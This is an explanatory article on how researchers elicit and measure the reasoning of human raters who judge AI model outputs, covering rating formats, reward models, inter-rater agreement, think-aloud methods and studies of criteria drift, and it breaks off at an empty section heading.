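# Eliciting human raters' reasoning when they judge AI model outputs

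## Rating tasks and the reasoning they do not record

People who build and study AI models regularly ask other people, called *raters*, to judge what the models produce. Raters include paid contractors, experts such as doctors or scientists, and ordinary users who click on the better of two answers. Developers use the judgements to train models, compare them and check automatic graders. The resulting datasets usually include the judgements but not the reasoning behind them. Research on eliciting raters' reasoning tries to recover it, mostly with methods from psychology, where researchers have long argued about how well people can report their own thinking.

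Two raters can choose the same response for different reasons, and the choice alone does not record those reasons. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who wants to keep the deposit because of scuff marks on the wall. Response A, which is four sentences long, suggests asking for an itemised list in writing, sending photos, and going to the local dispute service if the landlord doesn't reply. Response B is a page long. It covers the same steps and many others, but it also says that a landlord loses any claim to a deposit after seven days, which is false where the tenant lives. Both raters choose A. The first chooses it because it is short, and she never noticed the seven-day claim. The second doesn't mind B's length, but he knows the claim is false and thinks B would get the tenant into trouble.

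Their entries in the dataset are identical: this request, A chosen, B rejected. But their choices could differ if the responses changed. The first rater would lose her reason for rejecting B if it were cut to four sentences, even with the false rule left in. The second might switch to B if the rule were corrected, even if the response stayed the same length. A developer who trains a model on these labels can't tell from them whether the raters wanted a shorter response or a more accurate one.

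Real raters sometimes make the same choice for different reasons. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and elsewhere had seven students read 60 pairs of short stories by AI models. On one pair, two students who chose story A left comments. One credited A with a "greater focus on the abstract" and found B convoluted, while the other liked A for being "straightforward in depicting the stages of life". On another pair, a student chose A but commented that A was predictable and that B felt more authentic to human psychology. The student may have misclicked or may have preferred A for some other reason. Without the comment, nobody would have noticed the discrepancy. The students left 112 optional comments over 420 readings of a pair.

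### How raters give their judgements

In a *pointwise rating*, the rater scores a single response on its own, commonly from 1 to 5. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The rater can also indicate how much better it is. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers train models on human feedback, Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". He also describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. That scale has no tie, so the rater has to favor one response. In a *ranking*, the rater puts three or more responses in order, or at least picks the best one.

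In *rubric scoring*, the rater works from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and either scores the response on each criterion or marks the criterion as met or unmet. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each request can have its own list. For the deposit question, the list might include "advises asking for an itemised list" and "states no false rule of law". Of the four formats, this one comes closest to recording a reason, because the second rater's objection would have its own entry. However, it only works for criteria that the rubric's writer thought of, and a tick beside "clear" does not show what the rater found clear.

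Researchers often convert one format into another. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), for example, built pairs from pointwise scores by taking cases where a scientist had scored one AI-generated hypothesis above another. It is useful to collect both scores and rankings because, as *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) describes, the scores of competent models bunch at the top of a rating scale, where a ranking can still separate them. The format also affects the judgement itself. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", so even the difference between "slightly better" and "much better" is lost.

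Some datasets do include reasons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked raters in five countries to choose the best of four responses, and for 44% of the comparisons the raters also explained their choice in writing. Of the two earlier datasets the paper compares with its own, one has no written feedback and the other has it for whole conversations rather than single choices. A quicker option is to have raters pick reasons from a fixed menu. The raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) marked each choice as more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or "other". With that menu, the two deposit raters would at least have left different entries. But a reason given this way may not be the one that led to the rater's choice.

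### Reward models and what they assume

In 2026 developers use ratings mainly to rank models publicly, to check *LLM judges*, and to train models. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by the votes of visitors to its website, and Lambert puts the company's revenue at about $100 million a year. LLM judges are language models that rate or compare model outputs in place of people. In training, developers use the ratings through a *reward model*.

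A reward model is a program, usually adapted from a language model, that gives a numerical score for how good a response to a request is. Developers fit it to human judgements, then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a working system for chat characters that uses reward models fitted to preference data, both to guide training and to estimate how often a new version would beat an old one.

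To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the quality scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give A a 0.50 probability of being chosen, a one-point lead gives it about 0.73, and a two-point lead about 0.88. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Each label "A chosen, B rejected" raises r_A and lowers r_B. The two deposit raters' labels have the same effect on the scores, even though one rater chose for brevity and the other for accuracy.

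The formula assumes that a preference depends only on the separate quality of each item and never on how the two interact, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains for image models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it also assumes that all raters share the same underlying preferences, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values. If they did share the same preferences, their disagreements could only be noise around a common score.

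Suppose 70 out of 100 raters choose A. The fitted difference in quality is then ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. This describes the raters fairly if each of them would pick A seven times in ten. But the result is also 0.85 if 70 raters always want the short answer and 30 always want the long one, and then no rater behaves as the formula assumes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of rater types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. The same survey mentions people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different feature decides each comparison. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce this pattern.

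In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair of responses. Raters disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a set of pairwise comparisons, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where raters had scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained reward models on the data. One model, fitted directly to the combined HelpSteer2 scores, placed the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart where raters agreed and 1.34 points apart where raters had strongly preferred opposite responses. Models that used the Bradley–Terry formula likewise scored one response well above the other on divided pairs. A chatbot trained with these models is therefore rewarded almost as much for a response that only some raters prefer as for one that all of them prefer.

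Most of these disagreements between raters don't look like mistakes. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of them by cause, allowing each disagreement to have several. They found differences over length in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the responses. This is decent evidence against treating disagreement as pure noise. But the researchers classified the causes themselves, by hand, and agreed with one another only moderately when they did so independently.

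### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual check on raters is to have two of them judge the same items and count how often they agree. Say two raters judge 100 pairs and make the same choice on 70. That sounds respectable, but two people tossing coins would match on about 50. *Cohen's kappa* takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

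If each rater chooses A half the time, both choose A by chance on a quarter of the pairs and both choose B on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The correction depends on how often each rater chooses A. If each had chosen A on 80 of 100 pairs, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 70 matches would give a kappa of only 0.06.

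Two pairs of raters can both have a kappa of 0.40 for different reasons. In the first pair, the raters have the same criteria but pay poor attention, and each independently clicks the wrong response about 18% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.70. In the second pair, the raters make no slips, but one always chooses the shorter response and the other always chooses the more accurate one, and these are different responses in 30 of the 100 comparisons. The two pairs of raters can produce the same counts: both raters choose A in 35 comparisons, both choose B in 35, and they split 15 each way. Kappa is calculated from those counts, so it is the same for both pairs. More attention would fix the first pair's disagreements but not the second's.

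Asking people to judge the same items again helps somewhat, because the careless raters would match their own earlier choices only about 70% of the time, while the careful ones always would. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them, so a good deal of instability does occur in practice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also explain that repetition can't show whether raters are judging the same thing. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each can still give the same answers every time.

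Sometimes researchers can trace a disagreement to its source. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person and an LLM judge graded 521 fields of bibliographic entries and reached a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two fields that they graded by different criteria. For instance, the judge marked every mismatch in entry type as false, while the person followed a guideline that counted related types as partly right. Without that field, kappa rose to 0.77, and without the second disputed field, to 0.84. The researchers could trace the disagreement because the task had separate fields and a written guideline, whereas a bare choice between A and B can't be broken down in this way.

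High agreement can also hide differences in reasoning, as with the deposit raters, who agree completely. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, using a related task where people decide whether one sentence follows from another and write down why. When all four raters gave the same answer, their agreement on the type of reasoning was 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another, on a scale where 1 means identical.

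Researchers generally approve LLM judges by comparing the judge's agreement with people to the agreement among people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between judge and raters and 0.76 between raters, which the researchers considered about equal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies. Such figures show that a judge's labels are similar to people's on the items tested, but not whether they will stay similar when the items change. The judge in the short-story study tracked average human scores fairly well on an older set of stories (a correlation of 0.64). But in 59 of 60 cases on the new pairs, it favoured the model trained to reason at length before answering, while the students gave that model's stories only 55.2% of their votes.

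The students also disagreed with one another, matching on 53.9% of judgements, where chance would give 50%. The researchers attributed this to taste. For six of the seven students, the overall choice was closely associated with at least one of the five qualities they also judged, such as empathy or engagement, and the quality that mattered most varied from student to student. This pattern makes random clicking unlikely, but it is weaker evidence of the criteria the students used, because a student who had already picked a favourite could have rated the qualities to match.

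Settling cases like this requires finding out what the raters were thinking, which raises three questions. How can researchers elicit a rater's reasoning without distorting it? Do people form such a judgement by applying a rule, recalling a similar case, or comparing the response with their idea of a typical good one? And what information, alternatives and standards are available to all the raters of an item when they judge it?

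## Thinking aloud as evidence of how people judge

In a *think-aloud* study, people say their thoughts as they do a task, without explaining them. A researcher might sit beside a rater and record what she says as she compares the two answers about the deposit. The recording is useful only if she can put her thinking into words and talking doesn't change how she judges.

Many researchers still work from the account of thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). Other psychologists at the time dismissed what people said about their own thinking, yet accepted spoken answers in experiments without question. Ericsson and Simon wanted to treat both as behaviour that a theory has to explain. They argued that a psychologist who records speech needs at least a rough theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs a rough theory of the balance.

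### What people can report

According to their theory, people can report what they are paying attention to. That information is in short-term memory (now more often called *working memory*), which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time and loses old ones as new ones come in. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and the person may or may not be able to recall it later.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head works through intermediate results, such as the 3 to carry from 7 × 5 and the first product, 315, and can say each one as it comes up. Someone who adds 3 and 4 has no steps to report, because they just remember that the answer is 7. People also have no steps to report when they recognise something familiar, which takes about a tenth of a second, or do something they have practised until it needs no attention.

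A new rater may work through a response line by line and have plenty to report. A rater who has judged ten thousand responses may see at a glance that the same response is padded, and can then report only that verdict. So the most experienced raters, whose reasoning developers presumably most want, could report the least about how they reached their judgments.

Ericsson and Simon sorted reports into three levels by how much the person has to do before speaking:

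- **Level 1:** The person says words that are already in her mind. A rater mutters "seven days?" because that is exactly what she is thinking.
- **Level 2:** She finds words for something that she is attending to but that isn't verbal, such as the look of a solid page of text.
- **Level 3:** She has to filter her thoughts, or add to them, before she can answer. Drivers do this when a researcher wants to hear only about traffic hazards. Raters do it when a researcher asks why they chose A and they hadn't been thinking about why.

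Only Level 3 should change the judgement, because only Level 3 requires the person to think something she wouldn't otherwise have thought. Level 2 takes extra time, and she may leave things out when the task gets hard, but her attention stays on the same things. A request for reasons can redirect her attention. To answer, she may reread B, notice the seven-day rule, and find a reason for choosing A that she didn't have before. The request should make little difference if she was already weighing reasons, as raters who score against a rubric may be, at least for the criteria it lists.

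### Four ways of asking

A *concurrent* report, which the rater gives while she judges, comes closest to the thinking itself. It still leaves out whatever is automatic, and probably much that is half-formed or hard to put into words. Many reports that researchers call concurrent also come slightly late. Van den Broek (2026), in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, points out that readers in most such studies speak after each sentence or short passage. Stopping more often produces more data, closer in time to the thinking, but interrupts the reading more. With a page-long response like B, a researcher has to choose between fuller, more immediate reports and less interrupted reading.

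Thinking aloud can reveal differences that don't show up in test scores. Van den Broek describes studies in which schoolchildren who struggled with reading thought aloud after every sentence. Some mostly repeated or reworded what they had just read, while others drew heavily, and often wrongly, on what they already knew. The two groups did equally badly on tests of recall and comprehension, much as the two deposit raters make the same choice for different reasons. But the groups benefited from different kinds of teaching, which is fairly good evidence that the reports reflected a real difference.

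A *retrospective* report comes after the task. It can't disturb a judgement that the rater has already made, but she may have forgotten some of her thoughts and may fill the gaps with guesses. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found substantial forgetting or invention in retrospective reports on all four tasks they tried, even though people gave the reports immediately after each problem. They compared these reports with ones that people gave during the task, so the finding depends on how accurate those earlier reports were.

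The wording of a retrospective question can greatly affect the answer. A rater asked "How do you usually choose?" may theorise about herself and answer from a general idea of how one ought to choose. Ericsson and Simon preferred questions about a particular occasion, such as when researchers asked combat pilots about a time they had felt severe vertigo. They also preferred open questions to leading ones. A rater asked "Did you notice the seven-day rule?" can say yes without remembering anything, so it is stronger evidence that she noticed the rule if she brings it up herself.

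*Cognitive interviewing* combines thinking aloud with follow-up questions, or *probes*, usually to find out how people understand a questionnaire. Interviewers can ask about things that a person didn't mention, but this may draw the person's attention to something they had ignored. Interviewers can still miss problems that neither they nor the person thinks to raise.

A *written explanation* is the cheapest of the four, and most datasets with reasons contain this kind. A rater who types two sentences after choosing A will probably give her reasons for A and leave out that she nearly chose B. She may also defend a choice she never made, as people do in experiments on *choice blindness*, where the researcher secretly swaps their choice for another. Van den Broek notes that typing saves on transcription but requires more skill in expression. A rater may therefore write a short explanation only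 because she dislikes typing.

### How a rater answers a rating question

Following the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, survey researchers commonly divide how people answer a question into four steps: comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. The same steps can describe how a rater answers "How helpful is this response, from 1 to 5?"

| Step | What the rater does | What can go wrong | A probe for it |
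|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Decides what "helpful" means here | She takes it to mean "thorough", and another rater takes it to mean "safe to act on" | "What does 'helpful' mean to you in this question?" |
| Retrieval | Recalls what B contained and what she knows about deposits | She has forgotten the seven-day rule by the end of the page | "What do you remember from the response?" |
| Judgement | Weighs the good points against the bad | She can't decide how much one false rule should count | "What were you thinking as you made up your mind?" |
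| Response | Turns her opinion into a number | She calls B "pretty good" and gives it a 3, where another rater would give it a 4 | "What would a response need to get a 5?" |

Two raters can therefore give different scores even when they think equally well of the response. Pairwise comparison partly avoids this problem because there are no numbers to interpret, but each rater still has to decide what "better" means.

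Comprehension problems can be hard to spot without an interview. Binst and Smets (2026), in *The Serendiptionnaire*, interviewed 27 people as they filled in a questionnaire about happy discoveries on platforms such as TikTok and Spotify. One item asked whether they had come across something they weren't looking for. People who thought about a particular video said yes, because they hadn't planned to find it. But when they thought about the whole session, they often said no, because they had come for entertainment and found it. In another case, two people took "interest" to mean a taste they already had and "curiosity" to mean an attraction to something new, while a third understood the words the other way round.

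Binst and Smets interviewed people in rounds of nine and rewrote the items after each round. An AI developer could test a rating guideline in the same way before hiring hundreds of raters. The interviewer can interrupt people's thinking, because the aim is to repair the question. The answers are weaker evidence of how people judge. For instance, Binst and Smets asked in what situation a person would select "Strongly agree". The reply may show how the person understands the scale, but Ericsson and Simon would count it as speculation about a hypothetical case. It need not draw on memory of how the person answered.

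### Whether talking changes the judgement

*Reactivity* is a change in people's thinking or judgement caused by having to report their thoughts. Researchers test for it by comparing people who report their thoughts with people who do the same task in silence.

The early experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed mostly fit their theory. In one, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked silently on puzzles where they had to discover which feature, such as size or colour, marked the correct letter in a pair. The two groups solved about the same number, but those who talked took about 50% longer. The slowdown is consistent with the theory, because the talkers had to put what they saw into words.

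Asking for reasons had a larger effect. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, people who had to give a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did much better on a harder puzzle afterwards. In a follow-up experiment, people who only had to think of their reasons silently showed a similar benefit, so the improvement seems to come from working out the reasons rather than from speaking.

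In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory on a much larger scale by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared some form of spoken report with silence. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was −0.03. With groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The result held after they allowed for whether a task was mainly visual. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Every kind of report tended to make tasks take longer.

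This is strong support for the theory, even though one of its authors took part in the test. But effects that cancel out can also produce an average near zero, as Russo and colleagues had already found. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem, and thinking aloud made no significant difference to accuracy across all four combined. But it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose between two gambles.

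The drop in addition fits Ericsson and Simon's theory, since they had warned that talking could disrupt tasks that already fill short-term memory. The improvement with gambles is harder to explain. Students had to pick the gamble with the higher average payoff, for example a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21) or a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32). The numbers were easy to say, and the researchers had asked only for thoughts, not explanations, so the theory predicts that talking would make no difference. Perhaps talking made the students calculate more carefully. Each of these figures comes from only six students per condition, so the exact sizes of the effects are doubtful. Still, choosing between two gambles is the closest of the four tasks to a pairwise comparison of AI responses. Russo and colleagues sensibly concluded that researchers should check for reactivity in their own task instead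 of assuming that the theory rules it out.

All of these tasks have correct answers, whereas rating AI responses is often partly a matter of preference. In the best-known experiment on preferences and reasons, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from near the top to near the bottom of a list of 45. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The ratings of the students who had analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the others. Wilson and Schooler argued that people come up with reasons that are easy to put into words, and then adjust their liking to fit.

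The two groups rated the same jams differently, which is evidence of reactivity even though students have no duty to like the jams that experts like. The experiment doesn't contradict Ericsson and Simon, since a written list of reasons is a Level 3 report. Giving reasons made people better at the Tower of Hanoi and moved their jam ratings away from the experts'. In both cases, the researcher would have learned about a judgement that the person wouldn't have made in silence.

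Describing something can also make people worse at recognising it later, which is called *verbal overshadowing*. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a robbery. Of those who then described the robber's face, 38% later picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64% of those who did something else instead. Alogna and colleagues (2014) organised a large replication and found that the effect depended heavily on timing. It was about 4 percentage points across 31 laboratories when people described the robber soon after the video, and about 16 points across 22 laboratories when they did so 20 minutes later, just before the line-up. Some psychologists think that describing the face makes witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone, rather than damaging their memory of it. Either way, the risk is probably greater for raters of AI-generated faces or voices than for raters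 of text, which is already in words.

Researchers who want reasons as well as ratings can reduce these problems by collecting the rating first. This protects only the current item, because once a rater knows she will have to justify her choices, she may start looking for things she can easily justify. It's safer to have her judge a batch of items in silence before anyone mentions reasons.

A silent comparison group would show whether thinking aloud changes the ratings, but it has to be large. Suppose half of the silent raters choose output A, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% among those who think aloud. At the usual 5% significance level, the study needs nearly 400 raters in each group if each judges the pair once. A typical think-aloud study with a few dozen people can't rule out a shift of that size.

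### A session with a rater

The researcher begins with a neutral instruction, such as "Please say everything that comes to mind while you read these two responses and choose the better one. You don't need to explain anything to me, and there are no right or wrong answers." The rating question should be the same as in the real job. In the studies van den Broek reviews, students reading to study repeated and explained more of the text, while those reading for entertainment made more free associations and evaluations. A rater who thinks she is helping with research on chatbots may likewise read differently from one who is rating her fortieth pair of the day.

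The rater then warms up by thinking aloud. A sum such as 17 × 45 works well because it has steps to report, and after that the rater can practise on a pair of responses that the researcher won't analyse. Demonstrating the method on a real pair is risky, because if the researcher complains about length, raters may start to comment on length too. In some studies with young children, van den Broek and his colleagues gave the test leader a demonstration script that included several types of comment. In others, they left out the demonstration.

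During the task, the researcher speaks only when the rater has been silent for a while, to ask something like "What are you thinking now?" Russo and colleagues needed such a reminder only about once in 50 problems. Asking "Why do you prefer A?" would lead the rater to explain her choice instead of reporting her thoughts, and asking "What do you make of the seven days?" would reveal that the rule is important. The researcher can ask those questions after she has chosen, and should keep the answers separate from the think-aloud report.

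The researcher records the session, transcribes all of it, and divides the transcript into segments that each contain one idea. Two people then assign a code to each segment, without seeing each other's work. It's best to write the codes beforehand, because spoken thoughts are messy enough that categories made up along the way are hard for anyone else to apply. The scheme for this example has six:

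- **Reading:** repeats or rewords part of a response
- **Observation:** mentions a feature without judging it
- **Evaluation:** calls something good or bad
- **Knowledge:** brings in a fact or experience from outside the responses
- **Monitoring:** comments on her own understanding or progress
- **Decision:** states a choice

The transcript below is invented. The rater is comparing the two answers about the deposit, and the researcher prompts her once, before segment 7.

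| | What the rater says (invented) | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ask for an itemised list, in writing." | Reading | Reading |
| 2 | "Yeah, that's good advice." | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| 3 | "Okay, B. This is long." | Observation | Evaluation |
| 4 | "Loses any claim after seven days." | Reading | Reading |
| 5 | "Hm, seven days? Not sure I follow that." | Monitoring | Monitoring |
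| 6 | "My sister's landlord took money off hers after a month." | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| 7 | "Um, I'm just finishing the page." | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| 8 | "B's got a lot more in it than A." | Observation | Evaluation |
| 9 | "But A is nice, you could do it today." | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| 10 | "I'll go with A." | Decision | Decision |

The coders agree on eight of the ten segments. Given how often each used each code, they would agree on 18% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.76. In both disagreements, the first coder took a remark about length or content as an observation and the second took it as an evaluation. They could settle this with a rule that a segment counts as an evaluation only if it contains a word of praise or criticism. They should then test the rule on new transcripts, because agreement on these ten segments would be weak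 evidence once they had discussed them.

The transcript records more than her choice of A. It shows that she read the seven-day rule, doubted it, and remembered a case that seemed to contradict it. But it doesn't establish that the rule decided her choice. The last thing she praised was that A is easy to act on, and her remark about B's length may or may not have been a complaint. To find out whether the rule mattered, the researcher could ask her afterwards what she was thinking when she read it, or give similar raters a version of B with the rule corrected and see whether more of them choose it.

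Sessions like this take a lot of time, so some researchers now collect spoken thoughts online. Byrd and colleagues (2023) did so for a test of trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second. In two studies of 201 people, one in person and one online, thinking aloud did not disrupt performance compared with a control group. The recordings also showed whether people had stopped to reflect, which the answers alone could not. Most people who answered correctly had reflected, but some hadn't, and some of those who fell for the trick had reflected too.

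People can leave an online session more easily than a laboratory one. In *Does Thinking Aloud Affect Task Metrics?*, MeasuringU, a consultancy that tests websites, found that thinking aloud roughly doubled the dropout rate and made tasks take about 20% longer. It randomly assigned people to talk or stay silent in ten studies of travel, property and restaurant sites, and ended up with 221 who talked and 202 who didn't. When many more people leave one group than the other, the groups may differ despite random assignment. The raters who stay may be unusually talkative or patient, and patient raters might well judge a page-long response more kindly.

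## Studies that captured raters' reasoning as they judged

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *criteria drift* in their think-aloud study, *Who Validates the Validators?*, to describe how the outputs a rater sees while grading can change the rater's criteria. They recruited nine people who had built products with language models, including software engineers, startup executives and independent consultants. On a video call, each participant thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while working, then answered questions for about ten minutes.

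Participants judged output from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, which had processed 100 tweets. Its instructions were to pick out up to three well-known entities in each tweet, such as people or companies, to describe each one in a sentence, and not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants used EvalGen to assemble a set of automatic checks that would catch bad answers. This program proposes criteria, lets the user edit them, and drafts several checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these grades.

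The researchers labelled sentences of interest in each session's transcript, grouped the labels into themes for each participant, and merged the themes across participants. They drew the labels from the transcripts rather than from a scheme written in advance, so another team might have sorted the same remarks differently.

Five participants said things like "I guess" and "sure" in a questioning tone as they graded, expressing doubt that their thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades would not have recorded. Five of the nine also wanted to add criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied in this respect, both wanted to pass any answer in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

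The rule about hashtags caused more trouble. Some answers repeated a hashtag from the tweet, while others dropped the sign, turning "#Nike" into "Nike". One participant, deciding whether the second kind was acceptable, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another didn't want Nike listed at all if it came from a hashtag, and a third wanted it listed without the sign. EvalGen gave the last two the same check, which looked for the hash character and so matched only one participant's grades.

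### Why participants couldn't fix their criteria in advance

Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can settle all their criteria before looking at outputs. A rater can't list every way a model might fail. Even a rule she writes down may be unclear in cases she hasn't imagined. For example, "no hashtags" was unclear until an answer contained "Nike". Her standard may also depend on what the model can do. The two participants who moved from "all" to "most" seem to have adjusted to this model, and they might have gone back to "all" with a better one.

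The researchers doubt that more time would have solved the problem. They compare raters to judges in court, who keep meeting cases that existing law doesn't settle, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong. These comparisons make it plausible that drift could continue indefinitely, but 40 minutes is too short to find out. Two participants graded some answers before choosing any criteria and still refined their criteria later, but they had graded only five to ten answers first. Another participant thought that everyone should have to look at 20 or more before starting.

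Drift makes it harder to interpret a rater's consistency. One participant twice gave an answer a bad grade to match earlier grades, without believing the answer was bad. A developer who had only the grades would have thought the rater was reliable, but the think-aloud recording showed that the participant no longer agreed with the standard behind the earlier grades.

The study can't show how much participants' criteria would have drifted if they had worked in silence. Thinking aloud alone might not have had much effect, but EvalGen also prompted participants to say why an answer was bad, and they may have found new criteria partly because they had to explain their grades. This matters less to a developer who wants good criteria than to a researcher who wants to know how people normally rate.

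### Whether drift makes criteria better

A rater who changes her criteria may have understood the task better, or she may be reacting to the few outputs in front of her. Suppose she reads the two answers about the deposit and adds the criterion "states no false deadlines". This criterion would also help her judge answers to many other legal questions. But if she adds "is about four sentences long" because she liked Response A, she will mark down a good answer to a question that needs a page.

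In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write criteria before and after seeing model outputs, and interviewed them rather than having them think aloud. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had received help from a dietitian, tutor or teaching assistant. Each worked on three requests in one field, such as a request for weight-loss advice or for a hint on a half-solved algebra problem. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then read answers from three models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding to them. Three researchers developed a set of themes and sorted the criteria into them.

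People wrote roughly as many criteria in the second stage as in the first, but on different topics. Before they saw any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand or how it was laid out. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2 about ease of understanding and 1.4 about layout. The average number of criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The researchers suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's focus. But the second count includes only new and revised criteria, so the dietitians may have felt that they had already covered follow-up questions.

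Some additions look like improvements. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a model had recommended them, presumably because she already disapproved of them and the answer reminded her to say so. Other additions look more like descriptions of the answer the person had just read. After one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added that answers should say "right away" whether a food is ideal. The criteria from experts, lay users and language models became more alike in this way, because all three groups picked up features of the same answers.

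Szymanski and colleagues compare this to *overfitting*, in which a machine-learning model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They leave open how much of the drift was genuine. Their examples suggest it wasn't all imitation, because people who read the same answers sometimes drew opposite conclusions. One teacher decided that an explanation of quadratic equations should not describe what the discriminant does (it shows how many real solutions an equation has), while another wanted the discriminant's implications included.

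The study's design makes it hard to draw stronger conclusions. Participants revised their criteria partly because the interviewers asked them to, and no comparison group reconsidered its criteria without seeing answers. Nor did anyone apply the revised criteria to a fresh set of answers, which would have been the most direct test of overfitting. The researchers recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing a model's answers, so that the answers can't distract them from professional standards. This is the opposite of looking at 20 answers first. A developer could get the benefits of both approaches by keeping the first version of the criteria and asking for a reason whenever someone changes it.

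*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of overfitting, although it also didn't have participants think aloud. The researchers had 15 people at their own company, IBM, write criteria for an LLM judge and revise them until they were satisfied. Each person did this for six tasks that involved summaries of an article, emails about an office party, or answers to questions about company policy. The researchers logged the edits across 131 runs of the judge, collected surveys and written reflections, and together developed categories for the edits.

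When participants wrote criteria for scoring responses one at a time, their most common kind of edit (37%) was making a definition more specific. Some criteria became too specific. One said that a good summary "described dress worn by Vivien Leigh with details of price and date", which applies only to one article about a film costume. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the narrow range of examples, and suggest showing people several articles before they settle on criteria.

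The criteria also showed how differently people understood the same word. When judging whether an email was inclusive, some participants required it to mention many different holidays, while others didn't want it to mention any particular culture. One checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. The first two groups could easily have picked different emails as the best, and their choices alone wouldn't have shown that they disagreed about what "inclusive" means.

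Some participants changed their expected result to match the LLM judge's, especially after reading its explanation. One wrote that the judge "was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". This person may have noticed a real mistake or may have been swayed by a fluent argument, and a log of edits looks the same in both cases. The log also can't distinguish people who changed their minds from people who only changed their wording to get the judgments they wanted. Another participant complained that the judge was "opinionated" and did not enforce the criteria. A think-aloud recording would have been useful because people who are struggling to get the judgments they want tend to say so.

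### When criteria seem to settle

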